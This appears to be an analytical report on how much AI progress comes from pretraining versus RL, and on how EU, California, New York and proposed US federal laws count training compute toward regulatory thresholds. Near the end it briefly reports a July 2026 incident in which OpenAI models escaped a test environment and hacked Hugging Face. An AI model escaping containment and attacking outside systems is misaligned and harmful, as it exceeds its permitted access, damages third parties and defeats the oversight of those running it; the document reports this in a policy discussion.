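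Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss also hardly changed over a longer period, the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet on the public index, GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 152. So apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from changes after pretraining.

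Chinese models show smaller gains. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scores 4.7 points higher than the ordinary Kimi K2. DeepSeek-R1 scores only 2.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, but that comparison uses the March 2025 update of V3, which came out two months after R1 and had better post-training than the original V3. Ordinary versions often benefit from RL too, so comparing them with "thinking" versions can understate what post-training adds.

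A better base model does not guarantee a better final model. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Opus 5.5, released in September, had a higher loss of 0.243 but scored 177.4. The August model may have had less post-training, but Anthropic has not described that model's post-training.

### Why the gains can't simply be added up

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o to RL. The loss figures support this by ruling out better pretraining as the main cause, but they don't show that RL could have achieved the same improvement on any base model. Pachocki argues that most other techniques make use of intelligence that pretraining has already produced, and in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, better-pretrained models improved faster during RL.

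Measuring how pretraining and post-training interact would require a model with GPT-4.5's base and o3's post-training. If the gains added up, the model would score 159, which is GPT-4o's 127 plus 10 for pretraining and 22 for post-training. If a better base makes RL more effective, it would score higher. OpenAI has not released such a model. GPT-5.5 comes closest, with a loss similar to GPT-4.5's, but it dates from 2026 and had newer post-training than o3. Without that comparison, a fixed percentage of progress can't be assigned to either stage.

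### Faster pretraining progress in 2026

In METR's analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models, excluding one unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the plausible range at about 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心.

The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI already had a base model with a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5, but it went back to weaker bases for its next models, and GPT-5.5 only returned to about the same level. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.067 a year, three times the earlier rate. Part of the sevenfold acceleration therefore comes from OpenAI regaining a level it had already reached.

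This fits gw's explanation that OpenAI was catching up after its pretraining had stalled. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months, and gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves time for another, larger run. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

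Anthropic's curve also suggests that the sharp turn was specific to OpenAI. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell by about 0.031 a year, to 0.225 for Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026. That is less than twice the earlier rate, compared with seven times for OpenAI. The three latest internal models improved more quickly, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but three points in three months are weak evidence of a trend. The average over the 21 months from February 2025 could also hide a turn within 2026.

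Better pretraining probably contributed to one of Anthropic's biggest jumps, the Mythos Preview model of April 2026. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research that it would not describe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Mythos Preview's loss of 0.250, well below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.279, is consistent with that guess. However, Anthropic released several other models between the two.

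### Why capability scores did not speed up as much

Epoch AI's public capability index kept rising at about its usual rate when pretraining may have begun improving several times faster, although such a speedup might be expected to make scores rise faster too. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year.

Anthropic's index shows the same mismatch over a longer period. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141. At the rate implied by GPT-4.5, that alone would have added about 50 points. Astra scores 176.4, only 27 points more than o3, and that gain includes the effect of all post-training improvements in between. Either recent reductions in loss add at most just over half as many points per unit as GPT-4.5's did, or GPT-4.5 was a poor guide. Anthropic tests its own models at their best internal settings, which doesn't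 affect this comparison because both models are OpenAI's and were tested at their public settings.

METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that Megan Kinniment and two colleagues suggest models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss is measured one prediction at a time, without any reasoning, whereas capability scores usually come from models that reason at length. A new base model could be much better at immediate prediction but gain less from long reasoning, so its advantage would be smaller in its final answer. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports. Comparing old and new models at the same answer lengths would test the hypothesis.

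RL may also have slowed just as pretraining sped up and became the main source of improvement. A steady capability trend would then hide a change in the source of the gains. OpenAI's data fit this explanation, but the company has not published the RL compute figures needed to confirm it.

The acceleration in loss may also be partly a measurement artefact, a concern Toby Ord has raised about the shape of OpenAI's graph. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI itself acknowledges the held-out data set is small. The data set is also all code, so a developer that added more code to its pretraining data would improve its models' loss on this test more than their general capability.

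OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This could have affected the earlier part of the graph, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's figures correct for it. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and the model's total error is 900, or 0.90 per token. If the new one divides it into only 900 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token and appears worse. The change came too early to cause the drop in 2026, but it could have hidden progress before then. If loss had really fallen by 0.044 a year until February 2026, twice the measured rate, the acceleration would be 3.5 times instead of seven.

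### Compute, methods and answer length

When a developer improves a model without changing the base model, the amount of post-training compute, the methods and data, and the length of the answers can all change. The available comparisons usually don't separate the effects of these changes.

| Comparison | Gain in points | Post-training compute | Methods and data | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
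| Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet | 2.9 | Undisclosed | Probably better | Neither has a reasoning mode |
| Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6 | Undisclosed | Probably better | Much longer |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 15.5 | Probably rose by less than 10% of pretraining | New reasoning training | Much longer |
| o1 to o3 | 6.5 | Ten times more RL | Probably better | About a third as many tokens for the same score |
| o3 to o3-pro | 2.0 (public index) | Little or no change | Little or no change | More compute per answer |

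**Answer length** matters most when a model first learns to reason at length. By Ord's split, longer answers accounted for most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement on three science and mathematics tests. Giving more inference compute to a model that already reasons at length has a smaller effect on the index. o3-pro, which spends more compute on each answer than o3, scores 2.0 points higher, and GPT-5 Pro scores 0.3 points higher than GPT-5. Both differences are within the margin of error.

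Methods and data can raise scores without long reasoning. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than a quarter of the total rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before Anthropic had released any reasoning model. Anthropic may also have used more compute for that update. The timing of the industry's acceleration also suggests that reasoning was not the only cause. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first version of o1, though a fitted date can easily be off by several months.

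**Post-training compute** is the hardest of the three to isolate, because the step from o1 to o3 is the only one with a disclosed compute ratio, and that ratio is rough. o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and scored 6.5 points higher on Anthropic's index and 4.5 points higher on the public one. OpenAI also had four months to improve its methods between the two models, so the extra compute probably accounts for only part of the gain. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was much larger but took only a small amount of RL compute, which fits the diminishing returns seen in scaling experiments.

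A cleaner test would start several RL runs from the same base model, with the same data and methods but different amounts of compute, and compare the results at fixed answer lengths. Khatri and colleagues did such runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, but only on mathematics and, in most runs, with a single limit on answer length. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the test on saved checkpoints from one long RL run of a frontier model, since each earlier checkpoint has been trained with less compute.

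## What existing laws and bills count

The main laws with compute thresholds count more than pretraining, contrary to a common claim. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all include later training, and so does the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the American texts don't mention. No text clearly covers the training of teacher or reward models, and none counts the compute used to run a finished model for its users. These details rarely matter for a model far above or below a threshold, but they determine the legal status of one that crosses it only because of RL.

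The claim probably comes from the research that preceded the laws. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, uses "training compute" to mean only the final pretraining run, but notes that training compute has no agreed standard of measurement and that the EU chose a broader definition.

### The EU AI Act

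The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the cumulative compute used to train a model. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, this total covers all activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The recital doesn't mention RL, but its list only gives examples, and developers use RL to improve capabilities.

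The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lead to the same result. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says they count all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL updates the parameters, so it counts. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

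Developers measure the compute themselves. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The notification includes the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers usually set the compute budget of a large run in advance, so the two weeks can start before most of the training is done.

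A developer whose model's total exceeds 10²⁵ can still argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end then; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

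The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The guidelines also use a much lower number, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission raised the figure to this level after a public consultation because the smaller models among its original examples came from academic groups and research non-profits.

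### Modification by another company

Many companies train an existing model further instead of building their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model, which is more than a quarter of the combined total. The duties then cover only the changes and the new training data.

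The Commission intended the rule to exempt nearly everyone. A limit of one third of the original model's training compute must have seemed generous when fine-tuning took so little compute, but RL has made it easier to exceed. Cursor's own training accounts for 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5, or 5.7 times as much as Moonshot used for the Kimi models it is built on. That is well past the limit, so the rule would apply to Cursor if it offers Composer 2.5 in the EU.

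A company that modifies a model also needs to know how much compute went into the original. The Act requires developers to document their computational resources for the authorities, but the Commission's FAQ does not list compute among the information they must give to companies that build on their models. Developers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold may be exempt from both requirements. A modifier can still estimate the original compute from the number of active parameters and training tokens, if the developer has published them.

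### California and New York

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and that it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to "frontier models", defined as general models trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations stops developers from lowering their count by switching to integer arithmetic.

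California's SB 53 counts compute used after pretraining as well as during it. In AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it has used, or "intends to use", enough compute to cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its duties can therefore begin long before it has used that much. The duties are heavier for large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

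California has no equivalent of the EU's notification requirement. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. The report must include items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it need not include training compute. A company that puts its total at 9.9 × 10²⁵ doesn't have to show anyone the calculation.

California also can't designate a dangerous model below the threshold. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators excluded models that don't meet the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether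 outsiders can check.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold and the same counting sentence, word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

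### Federal rules, past and proposed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold with legal effect, a reporting requirement for models above 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers describe the order as counting both pretraining and post-training compute, but not synthetic data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

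Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would replace state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting with national ones. It again uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and names both fine-tuning and RL, but it differs from the state laws in several ways (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

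The bill's sentence on which compute counts ends with "other substantial modification", where California has "other material modifications". Elsewhere, the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such changes need not involve training, so the phrase fits badly in a rule about training compute. RL counts regardless, because the sentence lists it separately. But the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), shortens the rule to the original run plus "any subsequent substantial modification", so someone who read only the summary could conclude that RL counts only when it is substantial.

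The bill also omits the words "intends to use". It applies to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model with the required compute. That makes it less clear whether the duties begin at the start of a run or only when the total passes 10²⁶.

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review the threshold at least every two years and set it to include models that pose catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't. But the official could only raise the threshold. If better methods made models below 10²⁶ dangerous, Congress would have to lower it.

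The bill's heavier duties depend on how much money a developer takes in and spends. A large frontier developer is one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

In September 2026, the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for the committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic has since circulated a rival draft, which Hashim considers much weaker (2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill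 undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

The table compares the texts as they stand in December 2026. For inference, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the same answer as the table for the EU Act and the revoked order.

| Text and status | Threshold | Fine-tuning and RL | Synthetic data, teacher and reward models | Inference for users | Who measures, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines: in force, with fines since August 2026 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Count | Synthetic data counts; teacher and reward models unclear | Doesn't count | The developer, which notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing or knowing it will cross |
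| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Count, both named | Not mentioned | Doesn't count | The developer, from the start of a run meant to cross; it need not file the total |
| New York RAISE Act: takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Count, both named | Not mentioned | Doesn't count | As in California |
| US Executive Order 14110: revoked January 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Counted | Synthetic data and reward models didn't count; nor, usually, did teachers | Didn't count | The developer, which reported to the federal government |
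| FRONTIER Act: bill, no legal force | More than 10²⁶ operations | Would count, both named | Not mentioned | Wouldn't count | The developer; unclear whether from the start of the run or from crossing |

### A model that crosses because of RL

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 3 × 10²⁵ of RL, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

In the EU, the model crosses the threshold an eighth of the way through pretraining, so RL makes no difference to its status. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Releasing the model openly would not remove these duties.

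California's law covers this developer only because the law counts RL compute as well as pretraining compute. The model is below the threshold after pretraining and crosses it two thirds of the way through the RL run. The developer became a frontier developer when it started pretraining if it had already planned this much RL, and otherwise probably when it decided on the RL. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. It must also publish a safety framework if it earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

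New York will impose nearly the same duties from January. If the developer deploys the model before then, it will have to produce the state's transparency report only when it next deploys a new or substantially modified model. The FRONTIER Act would also cover the model, and how much the developer had to do would depend on its revenue and spending.

The result in the US also depends on whether RL compute includes the compute used to generate rollouts. "Computing for" RL most naturally includes it, because RL requires rollouts. But if a court counted only the operations that update the weights, and the developer had trained on a tenth of the text it generated, then 2.3 × 10²⁵ of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for RL would be excluded as generation. The model's total would fall to 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold.

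An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would struggle to check the developer's answer. If the RL run's utilisation was really 12.5%, but the outsider could only place it between 5% and 20%, their estimate for RL would range from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their estimate of the total would range from 9.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.28 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### A second company adds RL to an open model

Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL. The modification uses half as much compute as the original training, which is above the EU's one-third threshold, so the company becomes a provider under EU rules if it offers the model there. It has to document its changes and new training data, publish a summary of that data and have a copyright policy. If it releases the model free of charge under a free and open licence, it may be exempt from the technical documentation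 requirement.

Even with the original training included, the total is only 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model is therefore not presumed to pose systemic risk, although the Commission could designate it. No American law applies, because the total is less than 5% of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The EU result depends on how much compute the original model took. If the open model had taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one third would be 1.7 × 10²⁴, and the same RL run would create no duties. Several small modifications can also create no duties where one large modification would. If three companies in turn each added 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the open model, they would together add 90% of its original compute, but each would stay below one third.

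Splitting the work between companies can have a larger effect in California. Suppose the work on the 1.1 × 10²⁶ model from the previous example is split, so that one company does the pretraining and releases the weights, and an unrelated company does the RL. The RL is 37.5% of the original compute, so in the EU the second company becomes a provider, and its model is above 10²⁵.

SB 53, by contrast, defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". Under a literal reading, neither company qualifies, because one used 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the other 3 × 10²⁵, even though together they made a frontier model. A regulator could instead attribute all the compute to the company that finished the model, because the statute's total includes "the original training run". New York copied this wording, so the same ambiguity exists there.

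### Teachers, synthetic data and reward models

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI and its co-writers identify three uses of compute in this process: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its predictions. They find that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, was trained with 3% of the compute used to train its teacher and kept 97% of the teacher's performance. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger model, Behemoth.

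Whether a student model crosses a compute threshold can depend on which compute a law counts. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, provides predictions for 10 trillion tokens of text. A student with 50 billion active parameters learns from all of these predictions.

| Compute included | Student's total |
|---|---|
| Student's training only | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
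| Plus the teacher's predictions | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Plus the teacher's own training | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The EU's rules seem to count the compute used for the teacher's predictions, which serve the same purpose as synthetic data. Counting it would be enough to take this student past 10²⁵ FLOP. Including the compute used to train the teacher is harder to justify. Every student of this teacher would have 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP added to its total, so even a tiny one would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

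Synthetic data also raises a practical problem. Microsoft generated training text for phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A developer that uses another company's model this way may not know the model's size, and without it the developer can't calculate the operations used to generate the text. Epoch AI and its co-writers add that models now do more than write text. Moonshot used them to generate training environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking criteria, and developers use them to filter and rate data. Whether this work "directly contributes" to parameter updates is a matter of judgement.

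The joint article overstates the case for some of the texts when it describes the compute invested in reward models as entirely unaccounted for. The EU's recital covers all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, which surely include training a reward model, though the guidelines' focus on direct contributions is a reason not to count it. In the American texts, "computing for" RL could include at least the operations a reward model performs when it grades rollouts.

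Those operations can push a model over the American threshold. Suppose a model used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining and 1.8 × 10²⁵ in RL, with the RL counted at the usual 8 FLOP per parameter per token. If a reward model of the same size processes every rollout, it adds another 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 4.5 × 10²⁴ in all. The total rises from 9.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.025 × 10²⁶.

### Discarded runs, shared bases and later updates

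Experiments that contribute nothing to a released model don't count towards its total under any of these texts. That leaves out most of a developer's R&D compute, judging by Denain and Wu's estimates. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests would include failed experiments, but only for companies that already have a model above 10²⁶.

It is less clear how to count compute lost to interrupted runs. When training goes wrong, developers return to an earlier saved version and repeat the lost steps. Suppose the steps a developer kept used 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the steps it discarded used another 10%. An estimate based on parameters and tokens gives 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer counts only the steps it kept. An estimate based on chip-hours, speed and utilisation gives 1.045 × 10²⁶ FLOP unless the developer subtracts the lost time. The Commission accepts both methods, and a model of this size is far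 above the EU threshold either way. In California, the same choice of method would determine whether the law applies.

Several models can share one base, and the base's compute counts in full toward each model's total. If a developer pretrains a base with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and makes three specialist versions with 1.5 × 10²⁵ of RL each, every version has a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵. The developer has used 1.25 × 10²⁶ without making a frontier model. It might then train a fourth version on text generated by the specialists, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. The American texts don't specify whether the specialists' RL counts toward that version's total.

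The compute counted for successive updates depends on which model each update starts from. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL for each release. If each release continues from the one before, the totals are 8.8, 9.6 and 10.4 × 10²⁵, and the third crosses 10²⁶. If each release starts again from the base model, the total is always 8.8 × 10²⁵, even if the methods and data have improved a great deal. DeepSeek returned to the base model for R1 but fine-tuned it on output from R1-Zero, so a strict count might include some of R1-Zero's compute, while a simple one would not.

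An update can also take a model across a threshold after its release. According to Freshfields, the EU's guidelines treat a model as the same one from its first large pretraining run onwards, through development, sale and use, unless another company significantly modifies it. The developer's later RL therefore adds to the running total, and once the total crosses 10²⁵, the developer has two weeks to notify. The recital mentions only improvements made "prior to deployment", which a developer could cite to exclude later updates, though each update does precede the deployment of the updated version.

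California's law instead applies to each version of a model separately. In the example of successive updates, the third release is a frontier model and needs a transparency report before or when it goes on sale, while the second, which took 8% less compute to produce, can stay on the market without one.

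## Whether thresholds still identify the most capable models

A compute threshold can exclude a capable model or include an ordinary one, and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has done both. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is above it, with Epoch AI's estimate at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 reasons far better but is below it, at about 3 × 10²⁴. The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP now looks even less reliable. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A more complete count of training operations would probably put few of these models above the threshold, because much of their ability comes from better methods.

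### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who made the statement, said outsiders generally overestimate how much compute goes into Claude. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributes the figure to the company's chief science officer, who is Jared Kaplan. Both attributions may be right, since backslashN found the same claim in the essay on pretraining loss that Kaplan published that day.

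McCandlish's claim was about most Claude models released in 2026, frontier or not, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN, who took it to cover most of Anthropic's frontier models. A year's releases can include small, inexpensive models, so the claim could hold even if several of the most capable models are exceptions. Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable exceeded 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 did not. He bases these guesses on prices, loss curves and assumptions about how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips.

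The figure includes RL and other post-training, but it is less clear whether it includes the compute used to run teacher models. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the predictions of a larger Mythos model, and the EU's rules seem to count the compute used to generate such predictions.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the number. The company has reasons to publicise it, because it makes Anthropic look efficient and supports its lobbying for a lower threshold. But a lower threshold would also bring more Claude models under regulation, and IT之家 reports that McCandlish concedes the disclosure helps competitors.

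### Duties on models and duties on developers

Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Anthropic probably qualifies because of Fable 5.0, which Nesov estimates was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That doesn't bring its smaller models under the law, because most of the duties apply only to models that are themselves above the threshold. The table covers a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumes that its developer earns more than $500 million a year.

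| Duty under SB 53 | What it attaches to | Developer has another model above 10²⁶ | Developer has none above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at release | Each frontier model | Not required for this model | Not required |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Incidents involving a frontier model | Not required if only this model is involved | Not required |
| Published safety framework | Large frontier developer, for its frontier models | Required, but need not cover this model | Not required |
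| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developer, for its frontier models | Required, but need not cover this model | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff of a frontier developer | Applies | Doesn't apply |

The last column shows the more serious gap. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, another company with equally good methods could do so without ever training a model above that threshold, and SB 53 would then place no duties on it. California's legislators anticipated a similar problem. The statute, in AGORA's copy, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it doesn't mention frontier models from a leading company that fall below the threshold.

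A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the model in the table, and every duty would apply to that model. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, which implies that at least some of them took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Others took "considerably less" than 10²⁶, but Anthropic hasn't said how much less, and the lower threshold wouldn't cover any that took less than 10²⁵.

McCandlish also cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but lowering that threshold alone might not have made the hack reportable. SB 53 requires reports only of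 critical incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, so it might not cover a break-in that physically hurt nobody, however much compute was used to train the model. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The dispute over a 10²⁵ line

Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models, and its draft federal bill uses that number.

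David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in mid-October that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026), though he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

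The 10²⁷ figure is plausible for the very largest runs, which used just over 10²⁶ FLOP in the first half of 2025 and would reach about 8 × 10²⁶ after a year and a half of fourfold annual growth. But some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Nesov's guess is right, even Fable 5.0 would fall below a 10²⁷ threshold. Sacks is describing the models trained with the most compute, which are no longer reliably the most capable.

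The worry about small firms is better founded. Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations in 2024 implies a cost of about $7 million for 10²⁵, and the price DeepSeek paid for V3's pretraining implies about $20 million. A well-funded startup can afford either. It could also exceed 10²⁵ by building on someone else's model. The largest Llama 3 model took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if a law adds the original training to the total, as California's seems to, a startup that fine-tunes this model is over 10²⁵ before it does any training of its own. The EU avoids that result by asking whether the modification used more than a third of the original compute.

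Four days after Sacks's November remarks, McCandlish gave Anthropic's side of the dispute, arguing that a 10²⁶ line would miss capable models and disclosing that the lower line would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers because its training is more efficient. A company spokesperson had earlier defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Neither statement settles what would happen to startups. McCandlish's recommendation concerns large developers, and a revenue test like California's would exempt most young companies from the heaviest duties however much compute they used. Sacks's objection is therefore about how the bill defines a covered company, and a good definition could meet it without moving the compute line.

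The consequences of crossing the threshold also matter. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its frontier models. If they found that a model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure 50 or more people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, they would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then stop the release only if it persuaded a federal judge. A model above 10²⁵ without such capabilities would face little beyond evaluation. Even so, a fixed cost is a larger burden for a small developer. If an evaluation cost $500,000, it would add 5% to a $10 million training run and 0.5% to a $100 million one.

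### How many models exceed each line

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed published forecast. Its 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before.

Few of these models would be near the frontier. Kumar and Manning also expected about 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 to use at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest training run at the time, or roughly 60 over the four years. If the total above 10²⁵ reaches 300, most of those models will have been well behind the leaders when they were released.

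Events in 2026 give reasons to revise the forecast both up and down. Outsiders can overestimate compute by a factor of three or more, as Nesov did for the Opus 4 models. If compute grows fourfold a year, a threefold overestimate means that models reach a given threshold about nine and a half months later than expected. If outsiders had made the same error for every developer, the numbers forecast for the end of 2028 would not be reached until the autumn of 2029. But Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the error for other developers is probably smaller.

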